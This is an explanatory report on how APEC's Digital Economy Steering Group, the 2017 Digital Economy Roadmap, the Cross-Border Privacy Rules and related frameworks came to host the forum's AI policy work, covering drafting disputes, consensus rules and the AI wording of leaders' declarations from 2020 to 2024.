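# APEC's digital economy frameworks and the AI agenda built on them

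## How APEC works and what its Digital Economy Steering Group does

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is an intergovernmental forum of 21 members on the Pacific Rim. Twelve governments founded it in 1989 to promote trade and investment in the region, and its members now include the United States, China, Japan, Russia, Indonesia, Australia, Mexico and Peru. APEC calls each of them a "member economy" because Hong Kong and Taiwan (which takes part as "Chinese Taipei") are members alongside states. Members decide by consensus. Their commitments are voluntary, and nobody can take a member to a court or disputes panel for breaking one.

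APEC came to AI policy late, through its work on the digital economy. Its leaders adopted a dedicated AI plan, the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026–2030), only in November 2025, in Gyeongju, South Korea. By then APEC had a 2017 digital economy roadmap, a vision for 2040, and the Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG) to coordinate its digital work. Much of APEC's discussion of AI has taken place in the DESG, which follows the same rules as the rest of the forum.

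### From leaders to working groups

Leaders meet once a year and usually issue a declaration. Ministers for trade, digital affairs and other portfolios hold their own meetings. Between these meetings, the Senior Officials' Meeting (SOM) runs the forum. It oversees committees, which in turn oversee working groups where officials from members' ministries do the detailed work. The DESG sits under the Committee on Trade and Investment, while the older Telecommunications and Information Working Group (TELWG) sits under a different committee, for economic and technical cooperation. That committee's chair, Tran Bao Ngoc, told APEC in May 2026 that the committee and its groups play a "central role" in turning leaders' and ministers' commitments into benefits for people.

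APEC's host changes every year and sets the priorities. It can push an idea hard during its year, but afterwards it has to persuade the other members to keep it going. South Korea hosted in 2025 and China in 2026. At the trade committee's meeting in Guangzhou in February 2026, China presented four priorities, including digital cooperation, according to APEC's *Committee on Trade and Investment (CTI) Chair's Report* (2026). South Korea used the same meeting to explain what should happen next with the AI Initiative.

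That meeting was also fairly typical of how consensus works day to day. All 21 economies attended and considered ten proposals. At least half were projects that the proposing economy would pay for itself, and three were about AI and trade (one each from China, Indonesia and the United States). Every proposal drew comments from at least one economy, so the committee approved none at the meeting and gave members until 25 February to comment or endorse. The committee treats silence by such a deadline as agreement. A comment isn't a veto, and a two-week delay does little harm to a workshop. But APEC has no vote to override an objection, so one economy can block a proposal for as long as it keeps objecting.

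### Where the DESG came from

APEC's digital work began with e-commerce. In 1999 APEC set up an Electronic Commerce Steering Group, which dealt with consumer trust, privacy, customs and paperless trading, and in 2007 it placed that group under the Committee on Trade and Investment. In 2015 it added the Ad Hoc Steering Group on the Internet Economy, which had a broader remit and reported to senior officials. In 2017, at Da Nang in Vietnam, leaders adopted the APEC Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap, a voluntary framework with eleven key focus areas ranging from broadband to data flows.

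Senior officials settled the matter at Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, in November 2018, by creating the DESG to take over from both older groups. In the *APEC Action Agenda for the Digital Economy*, issued the same month, APEC (2018) welcomed the DESG as a "new governance mechanism" and promised three things by the end of 2019: a comprehensive work program for the Roadmap, a program of data and analysis to support it, and a look at further areas of work, since the technology was moving fast. The Agenda gave senior officials the "central role" and told them to report back within the year. (The leaders themselves were in poor shape for joint undertakings. Their Port Moresby meeting broke up without an agreed declaration, which had never happened before.)

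The DESG did not complete its own terms of reference until the third Senior Officials' Meeting of 2019, and an archived 2020 version of APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group* page shows that the report on the three promises was moved to 2020. Members adopted the work program in November 2020, about eleven months after the deadline. Such delays are typical of APEC, where leaders' deadlines are statements of intent and there is no penalty for missing them.

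### The terms of reference

The terms that governed the DESG from 2022 to 2025, which APEC (2022) circulated to its trade committee, split its reporting as a compromise between the two older bodies. The group reports directly to senior officials on the Roadmap, and to the Committee on Trade and Investment on e-commerce and digital trade, as the Electronic Commerce Steering Group used to. Privacy rules for companies clearly belong with trade, but AI could fall under either reporting line.

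The term "digital economy" can be defined narrowly, as online platforms and the activities that depend on them, or broadly, as any activity that uses digitised data. The current version of APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group* page puts its share of world output at 4.5 to 15.5 percent, depending on the definition. The DESG's mandate leans towards the broad one. Its job is to coordinate all of APEC's digital economy activities, find overlaps between them, design the templates other groups use for reporting, and review the Roadmap's focus areas from time to time. It must leave "specific matters and implementation" to the groups concerned and cannot give them orders. It needs senior officials' approval even to create a subgroup.

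The DESG must update senior officials regularly, "where appropriate", on emerging technologies and trends that affect the digital economy. Its terms of reference never mention artificial intelligence, but the group could take up AI under this duty without a change to its mandate.

The procedural rules are short:

- The group and its subgroups meet twice a year, alongside the senior officials, and one of the DESG's meetings should run back to back with the TELWG's.
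- Fourteen economies, two thirds of the membership, make a quorum. Below that number a meeting may go on, but its decisions have to go to the full membership.
- After one meeting without a quorum the DESG must notify the trade committee. After two in a row, senior officials decide whether it should continue to exist.
- A chair and two vice-chairs, from different economies, serve for two years. Members choose them by consensus, and there must be at least one vice-chair at all times.
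- The term ended on 31 December 2025, and the group could go on only if senior officials explicitly renewed it.

### Incheon, July 2025

Official APEC summaries include little about disagreements. 鄭, 蔡 and 王 (2025), three members of the Taiwanese delegation, wrote more openly about the meetings at Incheon, South Korea, in late July 2025. Their official trip report, *出席 2025年亞太經濟合作(APEC)數位經濟指導小組(DESG)暨資料隱私次級小組(DPS)第二次會議出國報告*, covers the DESG meeting and the meeting of its Data Privacy Subgroup the day before.

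Eighteen economies attended the DESG meeting in Incheon, including Australia by video link. Only 12 attended the Data Privacy Subgroup (DPS) meeting, too few for a quorum, so the subgroup could discuss matters but not make decisions. Its February meeting had also been close to the threshold, with 14 economies listed in *出席 2025年亞太經濟合作(APEC)數位經濟指導小組(DESG)暨資料隱私次級小組(DPS)第一次會議* (鄭, 蔡 and 王, 2025). Attendance appears to have been no higher a year after Incheon. *Enjoying Strong Support of the Motherland and Being Closely Connected* (2026), by Hong Kong's privacy commissioner's office (PCPD), mentions participants from 11 other economies at the July 2026 session in Chengdu, which again makes 12 if that was everyone.

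The subgroup also had no chair. The previous leaders' terms had ended in 2024, but the Japanese chair and a Chilean vice-chair stayed on as caretakers until members agreed on two new vice-chairs, one from the US Department of Commerce and one from a research institute in Shanghai. At Incheon the two new vice-chairs split the agenda between them, and nobody put forward a candidate for chair. The DESG had a chair, Ichwan Makmur Nasution of Indonesia's communications ministry, but no vice-chairs, although its own rules require at least one at all times. The selection procedure partly explains the vacancies, because any one economy can hold up a candidate indefinitely. Economies nominate candidates and state their preferences, and the APEC Secretariat then seeks consensus on the favourite. If that fails, it tries the runner-up, or members start again with new nominations.

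Members also disagreed over the subgroup's terms of reference, which they had to revise before the end of the year. The old text included the phrase "aligning domestic privacy legislation with the APEC CBPR system". CBPR stands for Cross-Border Privacy Rules, APEC's certification scheme for companies that send personal data abroad. China wanted the phrase removed, arguing that the scheme is a transfer mechanism as well as a set of privacy rules, and that not every economy has joined it. Russia supported China. The United States answered that the text should still stress the subgroup's role in making members' laws work together. China added that it had received the latest draft two days before the meeting and needed more time. Under the DESG's terms, members should try to circulate such papers two weeks ahead. Those terms were also unsettled, as members differed on how to report on the Roadmap,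 how long chairs should serve and how to arrange joint meetings. Australia, which led the redrafting, was to collect everyone's comments and circulate another version.

APEC (2025) described the DESG meeting as ending with "renewed momentum" for cross-border collaboration. Most of the two days went on policy dialogues, in which economies, companies and guest organisations described their own practices, and these seem to have gone well. In a session on regulation, APEC's research arm, the Policy Support Unit, sorted members' approaches to AI into dedicated laws, laws under active consideration, and reliance on existing rules plus non-binding guidance. China presented its rules for labelling AI-generated content, and Singapore its tests for large language models. Japan explained how a company can get permission for a limited trial that the normal rules would forbid, and gave the example of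 Yamaha, which applied to test electric bicycles faster than the road limits in Tokyo and other cities. An official from a smaller ministry can learn a good deal from such a session, which may work because nobody has to agree to anything.

### The end of the term, and after

In August 2025, before the DESG's term ended, APEC's digital and AI ministers said they expected both the DESG and the TELWG "to continue to deliver meaningful outcomes" (APEC, 2025). The DESG met again in Guangzhou at the start of February 2026, about a month after its term had ended, and discussed AI skills, live-stream shopping, children's online safety and the measurement of digital trade. Under its own rule, it could meet then only if senior officials had renewed it, so presumably they had.

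It is harder to establish what the renewal changed. APEC's *Digital Trade, AI and Online Safety in Focus at Asia-Pacific Policy Discussion* (2026), the release on the Guangzhou meeting, does not mention the new term, and the trade committee's report of the same month gives neither an end date nor any new rule. The group appears to have continued as before. Nasution was still chair, and the trade committee still listed the DESG among its groups, with the privacy subgroup under it. In July 2026, APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) was released under the DESG's name, and the chair's statement from an APEC roundtable on data that month named the group and its subgroup as places for further cooperation. Nothing suggests that the renewal removed the quorum, the consensus rule or the double reporting line.

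Renewal was not guaranteed, though, because it needed every member's consent, and one economy could let a group's term expire by withholding it. The Chemical Dialogue, another group under the trade committee, had terms of reference with the same end date. It had a quorum and a full program of workshops, and several economies and the chemical industry wanted it to continue. One economy objected because it thought bodies outside APEC already covered the work. APEC's *Annex B* (2025), a set of reports from the committee's groups, records the objection and notes that members discussed it without reaching agreement. That document lists nine groups. The committee's February 2026 list has eight and omits the Chemical Dialogue, which probably lapsed.

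### The Cross-Border Privacy Rules

The DESG mostly oversees meetings, surveys and projects. It also oversees the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which are firmer because an outside body checks whether named companies do what they have promised.

They address the problem that privacy laws differ from one economy to the next, while companies move customer data across borders all the time. APEC ministers endorsed a common set of privacy principles, the APEC Privacy Framework, in 2004, and leaders ordered the certification system into operation in November 2011. An economy applies to join the system, and a small Joint Oversight Panel (in 2025, officials from the United States, Japan and Singapore) examines the application. The economy can then put forward certifiers, known as accountability agents. The panel reviews each agent and recommends it to APEC's members, who approve the recommendation by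 consensus. A company that wants a certificate submits its privacy policies and practices to an agent, which assesses them against rules that are the same in every participating economy. A related scheme, Privacy Recognition for Processors, covers firms that handle data on behalf of others. Since 2010, a separate arrangement has allowed privacy regulators to share information and help one another with cross-border cases.

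Joining is voluntary for economies, and so is certification for companies. The nine participating economies are Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, Chinese Taipei and the United States. Australia, Canada and Mexico were among those absent when the privacy subgroup missed its quorum at Incheon. Malaysia applied to join on 1 July 2025, and Thailand was preparing to apply.

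The main weakness in this design is how certifiers are approved, because all 21 economies have a say even though only nine use the system. At Incheon, the recommendations for the American certifier VeraSafe and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry were still waiting for consensus. The Taiwanese delegates offered further explanation to any economy with doubts about their institute, but did not name any.

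In April 2022 seven of the nine participants (all but Australia and Mexico, which joined later) founded a Global CBPR Forum outside APEC. Their declared purpose was to create an international certification system, built on the two APEC schemes but run separately from them, that could admit members from anywhere. APEC could not have offered that, as its membership is closed to most of the world. The United Kingdom became an associate of the forum in 2023. Outside APEC, the participants also no longer need the consent of China and Russia to change a rule or approve a certifier. This was probably a second motive, though it isn't in the founding declaration. The dispute over wording at Incheon illustrates the advantage of not needing that consent, but it came three years after the forum was founded, so it cannot have been a cause.

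At the February 2025 subgroup meeting, China promoted its own rival initiative on cross-border data flows. It called its regime more open than the CBPR system because a firm can send the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people abroad without a prior filing. The American delegates asked what counted as "important data" under the Chinese rules, and the Chinese side replied that this was for its legislature to explain.

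### What voluntary rules yield

Critics often complain that APEC's reliance on consensus and voluntary terms produces much talk and little else. The privacy rules support this complaint because they are the strongest example in the field, yet few companies are certified under them. In July 2025, almost fourteen years after leaders gave the order for the rules, 83 companies across the region held the main certificate. South Korea and Singapore had 12 each, Japan about four, and Taiwan one. Including firms with the processors' certificate and every entity the certificates cover brings the total to about 2,000, which is still tiny for a region that includes the American, Chinese and Japanese economies.

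Consensus only partly explains this. APEC also cannot pass a law that accepts a certificate as grounds for sending data abroad, and without such a law, a company has little reason to spend the money and effort to get one.

Its defenders would say that it was never meant to. *Trade, Digital And Sustainability In Focus As Senior Officials Call For Ambition*, an APEC release carried by the New Zealand news site Scoop in August 2025, called the forum an "incubator of ideas". On this view, members try out an arrangement in APEC without committing to it, and those who like it write it into treaties and statutes elsewhere. This does happen, as the privacy rules again show. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, recognises the CBPR system as a valid way to move personal data between the three. Chile has never joined the system, but its delegates told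 the February 2025 meeting that Articles 27 and 28 of their new data protection act, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, would let the authorities accept CBPR certification as a lawful basis for transfers, provided the system meets the act's standards.

So the incubator argument holds up, within limits. But Chile's main reason for the reform was to make the act compatible with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in the hope that the EU would formally find Chilean protection adequate. The APEC certificate is one of the routes the act permits for data transfers.

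## The 2017 Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap and the AI work filed under it

The Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap, which the DESG oversees, is seven pages long. APEC's groups report their digital projects under its eleven key focus areas. AI is not one of these areas, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the text, though it did appear in one of the drafts.

### Negotiating the text

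In 2016 senior officials agreed that the chair of the Ad Hoc Steering Group on the Internet Economy should circulate a consultation paper for a roadmap. The United States and China then co-convened the drafting. Three drafts from 2017 survive on a Taiwanese government website for officials' trip reports. A member that wanted different wording put it in square brackets with its name beside it, and the brackets stayed until every member could accept the same text. The strike-outs are missing from these copies, so it isn't always clear whether a member wanted a phrase included or removed.

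The draft was eight pages long after a meeting in Hanoi in May. Two rounds of written comments had lengthened it to 17 pages by 23 August, and two days of talks in Ho Chi Minh City cut it to seven.

One dispute was over what kind of document the Roadmap should be. In APEC's *Clean Draft* (2017), the version from Hanoi, it was "intended to highlight the key areas and actions" for cooperation. China proposed that it should "provide a comprehensive and coherent framework by 202X", with the year left open. Members could pick what they liked from a list of highlights, but a comprehensive framework with a date would give others a reason to check what they had done by then. In the draft that APEC (2017) circulated on 23 August, Japan and the United States appear to favour "highlight", and China and Australia "comprehensive framework". Chinese Taipei suggested leaving the date to whichever body took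 over the work, or using 2020 if members insisted on one.

The version APEC (2017) issued three days later from the Ho Chi Minh City meeting had no brackets. It described the Roadmap as "a framework that provides guidance on key areas and actions", and that wording did not change afterwards. China got the framework it wanted, but the text did not call it "comprehensive" or set a date.

Members also disagreed about who should carry out the Roadmap and when to start. China wanted to keep the Ad Hoc Steering Group going until the end of 2019. The United States said in a May drafting note that APEC is "bottom-up" and should leave the work to its working groups. Russia wanted to divide the coordination between the e-commerce and telecoms groups, have each economy draw up a voluntary action plan, and allow the Roadmap to be revised every four years. As late as 26 August, the options were still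 to start as soon as senior officials endorsed the text or to start from 2018, with allowance for members' resources. Malaysia and China preferred the second option.

None of it survived in the final version, which APEC (2017) dated 24 October and put before senior officials at Da Nang in November. Its two sentences on implementation make senior officials responsible for monitoring progress and reporting to ministers "periodically". The only dated targets are two for internet access, which APEC had set in 2000 and 2010. This made the Roadmap easy to agree on, but it also meant that nobody could later show that it had failed. APEC did not settle the question of a coordinating body until it created the DESG a year later.

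### The eleven key focus areas

The areas, slightly shortened, are:

1. Digital infrastructure
2. Interoperability
3. Universal broadband access
4. Holistic government policy frameworks
5. Coherence and cooperation of regulatory approaches
6. Innovation and the adoption of enabling technologies and services
7. Trust and security in the use of information and communication technologies
8. The free flow of information and data, "while respecting applicable domestic laws and regulations"
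9. Baseline measurements of the internet and digital economy
10. Inclusiveness
11. E-commerce and cooperation on digital trade

Five of these areas matter most for AI. Area 5 starts from the complaint that companies face an "alphabet soup" of laws, codes and court judgments. The May draft called for "greater alignment" of members' regulation. China preferred "mutual understanding" and stronger cooperation. The final text includes both, plus respect for each economy's own choice of policies. Two economies with quite different AI laws can therefore both follow area 5, provided they talk to each other.

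Area 6 encourages research, investment and the use of new technology by businesses and governments. Area 7 treats privacy and security as conditions for trust, and calls for governments, companies and academics to work on them together. Area 8 deals with data, which AI developers need in large amounts. Area 10, the longest of the eleven, covers digital skills, the gender gap, small firms, disadvantaged groups and the use of many languages online, so almost any training course on AI fits under it.

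In the 23 August draft, Russia's alternative version of Area 6 listed examples of enabling technologies, including cloud computing, the Internet of Things, big data, digital identity, artificial intelligence and quantum technologies. By 26 August, both the list and a reference to cloud computing that had been in the text since May were gone, which suggests that members had decided against naming technologies and had no particular objection to AI. The final text refers to "digital technologies, services and platforms".

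### How AI got in

The Roadmap's general wording made it easier to file AI work under it, as did two clauses in the introduction. In one, members agreed to "concentrate, but not limit" their work on the eleven areas. In the other, they called the Roadmap a "living document", a phrase that South Korea had asked for in May. A working group that wanted to run an AI workshop in 2024 therefore did not have to show that the 2017 Roadmap was written with AI in mind.

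The Roadmap was a living document, but it had no procedure for changing it, since Russia's four-yearly revision had been dropped. The DESG may review the focus areas, but they have not changed since 2017. Updates were made instead through the Work Program, which the DESG's members adopted in November 2020 to cover the years to 2025. It divides each focus area into narrower priority areas, and other APEC groups report their projects against these. According to APEC, completing the projects "will achieve the attainment" of the relevant focus area. This is doubtful, because an area like "inclusiveness" has no target that would show whether APEC had attained it.

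By 2024 the Work Program had 56 priority areas. One of them, under area 6, names AI and calls for groups to identify "new technological trends, e.g. AI, 5G, blockchain" and their applications. Others refer more loosely to "emerging technologies".

### The compromise on data

Area 8 took longer to settle than most of the text. On 23 August, members still disagreed on its title. China proposed "legitimate" cross-border information flow, Japan "the free flow of information", and South Korea "free cross-border data flows". Japan also wanted a sentence recognising the importance of the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, but the final text omits it.

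On 26 August members were still arguing over single words. Japan, the United States, Australia and Mexico wanted to include the word "free", and China almost certainly wanted it out. Vietnam and Russia supported "applicable" before "domestic laws and regulations". The final version includes both words, and its respect for domestic law extends to every member, including governments that restrict data exports.

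Members dropped a passage from area 4 that gives some idea of how much the word "free" meant. The United States and Australia wanted economies to avoid barriers to digital trade "such as unnecessary data localisation requirements", meaning rules that data must stay on servers inside the economy. At least China and Russia seem to have opposed this. China made its own proposal, which asked members to avoid policies that lead to tax avoidance by multinationals, technology monopolies and obstacles to technology transfer. The final text contains neither proposal.

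The word therefore stayed in the title, but the one concrete restriction that would have given it some force disappeared. An economy can require all personal data to stay within its borders and still be consistent with area 8, because that requirement is an applicable domestic law. This leaves open whether AI developers may train a model in one economy on data from another, which is the question they would most like answered. A text that answered it would probably not have had 21 signatories, and area 8 at least gives members a standing reason to discuss the subject.

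### What APEC's groups reported in 2024

Each year the DESG collects other groups' initiatives and sorts them by focus area. In APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group 2024 Report* (2024), it counted 115 initiatives across 23 groups. Inclusiveness had the most, with 27, partly because Peru, that year's host, had made it a priority. E-commerce and digital trade had 12, a small increase. Measurement came last, as it had in 2023, with one initiative, a study of how digitalisation relates to digital trade.

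The DESG reached its total of 115 by counting activity that touches on digital matters, and other groups would presumably have carried out much of it without a Roadmap. Many of the entries are publications, some of them write-ups of workshops held in 2023, and APEC's Digital Week is counted three times because it took place alongside three meetings. The annex also includes a sports policy meeting in Taipei and a seminar on converting coal-fired power plants to energy storage, yet 25 of the 56 priority areas have no entry.

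Five entries in the annex have "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their titles, counting each entry once, under the focus area where the DESG filed it, and ignoring cross-references to other areas.

| Initiative | Focus area | Group listed |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop on public-private partnerships in AI | 2. Interoperability | DESG |
| Workshop on AI and professional qualifications | 2. Interoperability | Human Resources Development Working Group |
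| Workshop on AI in assessing atmospheric corrosion | 6. Enabling technologies | Policy Partnership on Science, Technology and Innovation |
| Forum on AI-driven green jobs | 10. Inclusiveness | Human Resources Development Working Group |
| Report on AI-enabled collaboration in vocational training | 10. Inclusiveness | Economic and technical cooperation committee; Small and Medium Enterprises Working Group |

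(The vocational training report came out of a project with a human resources number, so that group arguably has three of the five.)

None of the five is filed under regulatory coherence, trust and security, or data flows, the areas closest to what people usually mean by AI governance. But a count of titles could miss things, and the filing is rather arbitrary. For instance, the workshop on public-private partnerships is filed under interoperability, though it has little to do with it. A roundtable on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) is also filed there, while the priority area that names sandboxes is empty.

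Another eleven entries mention AI only in their descriptions. Three of them are under regulatory coherence. One concerns network security and another is for regulators who want to digitise their paperwork. The third is more relevant, a study of technical standards in services that uses AI as one of its three case studies. Digital Week, which the DESG listed under all the areas, included the responsible use of AI among its topics. Responsible use did come up, then, but most of what APEC's groups did on AI in 2024 was about using it and training people for it, and the priority area that names AI was one of the 25 with nothing listed beside them.

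### One project: AI in trade

A South Korean project, a policy dialogue on AI in trade (DESG_203_2024A), was more ambitious. In 2023, the APEC Business Advisory Council, a group of executives who advise APEC's leaders, called for a joint policy response to generative AI. South Korea's trade ministry turned this into a proposal in 2024, with Australia, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Peru, the Philippines and Chinese Taipei as co-sponsors.

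The project's total value was US$220,159, according to its entry in APEC's project database (APEC, 2024). APEC provided US$110,499 from a sub-fund for digital innovation, and co-funding covered the other US$109,660. To qualify for the sub-fund, the ministry argued that the project would contribute to five of the Roadmap's focus areas, 4 to 8. These include regulatory coherence, trust and security, and data flows, none of which had an AI title in the 2024 report. Although the Roadmap is voluntary, the ministry used it to support its request for funding.

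South Korea promised three outputs:

- a research paper of at least 30 pages, at its own expense, on existing AI governance principles, the effects of AI on trade, and what APEC might add;
- a one-day workshop with at least six speakers, covering AI in trade procedures, cooperation on AI standards and the differences between members' rules;
- a summary of the workshop, for publication together with the paper.

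The proposal states its modest aims plainly in one place, where it offers "a hint of idea" on policy frameworks and regulatory cooperation. Elsewhere it states in advance that the work will serve as evidence that coherent AI policies "could unlock further economic potential", which is too confident because the research paper was supposed to find out whether that was true.

At the DESG's Incheon meeting in July 2025, South Korea announced that the workshop would take place on 30 July, two days after the meeting closed. The project was due to finish on 30 June 2026. In March 2026 the database still listed it as "in implementation", and the combined report does not appear to have come out since. The report was mainly meant to advise members on what APEC could do about AI and trade. It would have been late for that even if it had arrived on the due date, because leaders had adopted the AI Initiative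 about eight months before. The workshop may still have helped, since it came three months before the leaders met, but no published results show whether it did.

China also held a project at Incheon, a dialogue on 26 July with ten experts on AI governance and technology. Its co-sponsors were Hong Kong, Indonesia, Russia and Singapore, none of which had sponsored the South Korean project. The lack of overlap is striking, but two projects are too few to prove that members have split into camps over AI.

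### Competing for funds

Funding for such projects, at least digital ones, has become harder to get. An economy first submits a concept note, a short outline of the project, and APEC considers these in two sessions a year. In the first session of 2025, according to 鄭 and colleagues, members submitted 96 concept notes, of which 57 (59 percent) won funding. The science and technology partnership and the subcommittee on standards did best. The DESG won one grant from the digital innovation sub-fund.

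The chances of funding looked worse in the second session. The sub-fund had 37 applications, four of them from the DESG, and the APEC Secretariat expected to support seven or eight, or about one in five. There was no shortage of ideas on AI. The proposals at Incheon included a Chinese project on public AI literacy, an Indonesian one on ethical AI for small businesses run by women, and another South Korean one, on AI in supply chains.

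The Roadmap can make an AI project eligible, but it has no budget. Economies that can fund their own projects, as South Korea did with its research paper, therefore have more say over what happens under the Roadmap.

### Renewing the Work Program

The Work Program ran to the end of 2025, and early that year the DESG formed a small group to write the next one. China volunteered to lead the group and presented a draft at Incheon. The draft kept all eleven focus areas and added new priorities under them, including AI governance and the labelling of training data (tagging the examples a model learns from). It would have made AI governance a named part of the Roadmap's work for the first time.

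Later in the same meeting, China unexpectedly gave up the lead and said the APEC Secretariat, as a neutral third party, should handle the revisions. The Secretariat replied that this was not its job and asked whether another economy would volunteer. Chinese Taipei immediately did. The Taiwanese delegates recorded no reason for China's decision. Chinese Taipei's offer was awkward because it would have put Taiwan in charge of a Chinese draft a few months before China took over as APEC's host.

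It is unclear what, if anything, members adopted after that. APEC's page on the DESG, last updated in January 2026, still lists the 2020–2025 program under "current activities" and lists no successor. When the DESG met in Guangzhou that February, its discussions still centred on cooperation under the Roadmap, and APEC's release on the meeting doesn't mention a new program. There was still no public sign of one in the summer. Members may have agreed on a text without publishing it, but it seems at least as likely that a draft stalled, given what was happening to the group's other papers at the time.

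The Roadmap has no end date, so it did not lapse with the Work Program. In their July 2026 statement, the digital and AI ministers still cited its implementation alongside that of the AI Initiative (APEC, 2026). The Initiative's five-year term began just as the Work Program ended, which may have made a new program seem less urgent, at least to members who mainly wanted a place for AI work.

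## Vision 2040, the Aotearoa Plan and the AI wording of leaders' declarations, 2020–2024

In November 2020, the same month that the DESG's members adopted the Work Program, APEC's leaders adopted the Putrajaya Vision 2040, a much broader, one-page statement of what APEC is for. Leaders reaffirmed it in each of the next four years, each time repeating its wording on digital matters almost unchanged.

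### After the Bogor Goals

APEC needed a new statement of purpose because the final deadline in its old one, the Bogor Goals, was 2020. At Bogor, Indonesia, in 1994, leaders had promised free and open trade and investment by 2010 for industrialised economies and by 2020 for developing ones, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022). The APEC Vision Group (2019), which was asked to propose a successor, met four times and produced a draft vision with ten recommendations. Members had still not reached free trade in 2020. In APEC's *2020 Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2020), leaders welcomed "significant progress" under the Bogor Goals and recognised that "more needs to be done".

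In *Introducing the Aotearoa Plan of Action* (2021), APEC presented the Vision and its implementation plan as replacements for the Bogor Goals and their action agenda. But in the Vision itself, APEC's leaders promised to "further advance" the Bogor Goals, in effect keeping the aim without its deadline. The Vision's 2040 date is for achieving "an open, dynamic, resilient and peaceful Asia-Pacific community", which trade statistics cannot measure.

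The Vision has three "economic drivers": trade and investment; innovation and digitalisation; and growth that is sustainable, secure and widely shared. Under the second, leaders promised a "market-driven" environment, better digital infrastructure and a narrower digital divide. They also promised to cooperate on "facilitating the flow of data" and on building the trust of consumers and businesses in digital transactions.

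The Vision omits both the word "free" and the reference to domestic law that members had argued over in the Roadmap. Governments on either side could therefore sign it, which is probably why this wording has lasted.

### Individual and collective actions

Leaders gave senior officials a year to write a plan for carrying out the Vision, and officials delivered it on time. In the declaration that APEC (2021) issued from New Zealand's online summit on 12 November 2021, leaders endorsed the result, APEC's *Aotearoa Plan of Action*. (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand.)

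The Aotearoa Plan follows Vision 2040 sentence by sentence. It turns each promise into an "objective" and lists under it a test of progress, individual actions for each economy to take at home, and collective actions for members to take together.

The individual action on data and trust is for economies to "work on facilitating the flow of data" and strengthen trust. Progress is judged by whether the region is "cooperating on facilitating the flow of data". Both restate the original promise with slightly different grammar, so an economy could have almost any policy on data and still report that it was working on data flows.

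The collective actions are more specific, and there are 17 of them under the two digital objectives. Members agreed, among other things, to:

- share best practice on the rules for digital trade;
- support the development of international and regional standards for the digital economy;
- cooperate on protecting consumers online;
- teach digital skills;
- help businesses settle cross-border disputes with each other online.

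They also agreed on "prompt and effective implementation" of the Roadmap, but the Roadmap has no end date and hardly any targets, so it is hard to judge whether implementation is prompt.

The plan does not mention artificial intelligence. The closest it comes is in two collective actions, one to "adopt new and emerging technologies" and another to work on frameworks for the "development, application, uptake and management of new technologies". Those frameworks could easily include AI policy, and "management" is broad enough to cover limits on the use of AI as well as encouragement to use it. Like the Roadmap, the plan leaves room for members to address AI but does not require them to.

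APEC promised "measurable elements" in its release on the Aotearoa Plan. These are in the section on the environment, where members restated two existing targets: to double the share of renewables in the region's energy mix between 2010 and 2030, and to cut energy intensity (energy used per unit of output) by 45 percent between 2005 and 2035. The digital section has no numbers. Officials mostly compiled leaders' earlier commitments, which included very little on digital matters that could be measured.

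### How APEC checks its progress

According to APEC's *Review and Renewal* (2021), the plan's monitoring section, each economy was to present some of its individual actions by the end of 2023 and then report on them every two years. The reports are voluntary. An economy may also remove actions from its list when it reports, which can improve its record.

APEC's committees also report every two years, using indicators they choose with the Policy Support Unit to judge progress across the region. Members review the collective actions every five years, in 2026, 2031 and 2036, and can add, change or drop them. The 2026 review was therefore the first scheduled opportunity to write AI into the plan.

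The committee for economic and technical cooperation endorsed its first evaluation in November 2023. This established a set of indicators, which the committee's 14 working groups revised in May 2025 for the second. In that second evaluation, APEC (2025) reported these changes in digital access between 2021 and 2023:

- The share of people using the internet rose from 74.6 to 80.4 percent.
- Active mobile broadband subscriptions rose from 110.6 to 133 per 100 people.
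- The average monthly cost of fixed broadband fell from US$27.73 to US$24.85.

Fixed broadband lagged, with only 33.9 subscriptions per 100 people in 2023, and many rural areas had none. Trade in information technology goods fell, although trade in information technology services grew. The evaluation tentatively attributes the fall to uncertainty over trade policy.

AI comes up once in these findings, in a remark that members should build trust, safety and fairness in the use of "digital technologies such as AI" so that markets do not fragment. The remark has no accompanying figure, and the findings on the plan also include no figure for data flows or consumer trust, the two subjects where the Vision's digital promises bear most directly on AI. One indicator the groups added in 2025 counts fixed broadband connections of at least 256 kilobits per second, a threshold from the early days of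 broadband.

The evaluation also suggests that "coordinated policy actions" are beginning to produce results, but its numbers do not establish this. Internet use was rising in most of the world in those years, and the findings contain no comparison that would separate APEC's contribution from everyone else's. The evaluation covers only part of APEC's digital work, since the DESG, which sits under the trade committee, was not among the 14 groups.

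### The five declarations

Leaders can say more about AI in their yearly declarations than in a plan meant to last two decades. After the Kuala Lumpur and New Zealand declarations, APEC issued the *2022 Leaders' Declaration* (2022) in Bangkok, the Golden Gate Declaration (APEC, 2023) in San Francisco and the Machu Picchu Declaration (APEC, 2024) in Lima. Only the Lima declaration mentions AI. For the other four, the table gives the closest passage.

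| Declaration | Names AI? | Operative words | Verb | Body tasked | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, 2020 | No | "promote innovative technologies" | Aim to | None | None |
| New Zealand, 2021 | No | "encourage the development and application of new technologies" | Will encourage | None | None |
| Bangkok, 2022 | No | "harness new and emerging technologies", by way of the Roadmap | Will accelerate | None | None |
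| Golden Gate, 2023 | No | "explore a concerted and collaborative policy response" to digital technology | Will explore | None | None |
| Machu Picchu, 2024 | Yes | "recognize the potential of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for driving innovation" | Recognise | None | None |

All of this wording comes from texts that the 21 economies agreed on. The host issues a chair's statement on its own authority, and other members are not bound by it. The distinction became important after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In Bangkok, leaders agreed to include a paragraph on the war in the declaration, which said that "most members" condemned it and that there were "other views". In San Francisco they could not agree, so the United States put the language on Ukraine and Gaza into a separate statement, which does not mention AI. In it, APEC (2023) recorded that some leaders had objected to including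 that language in the declaration because they did not think APEC was a forum for geopolitics. Peru also issued a chair's statement alongside the 2024 declaration, according to APEC's (2024) release on the Lima meeting, but the sentence on AI is in the agreed text.

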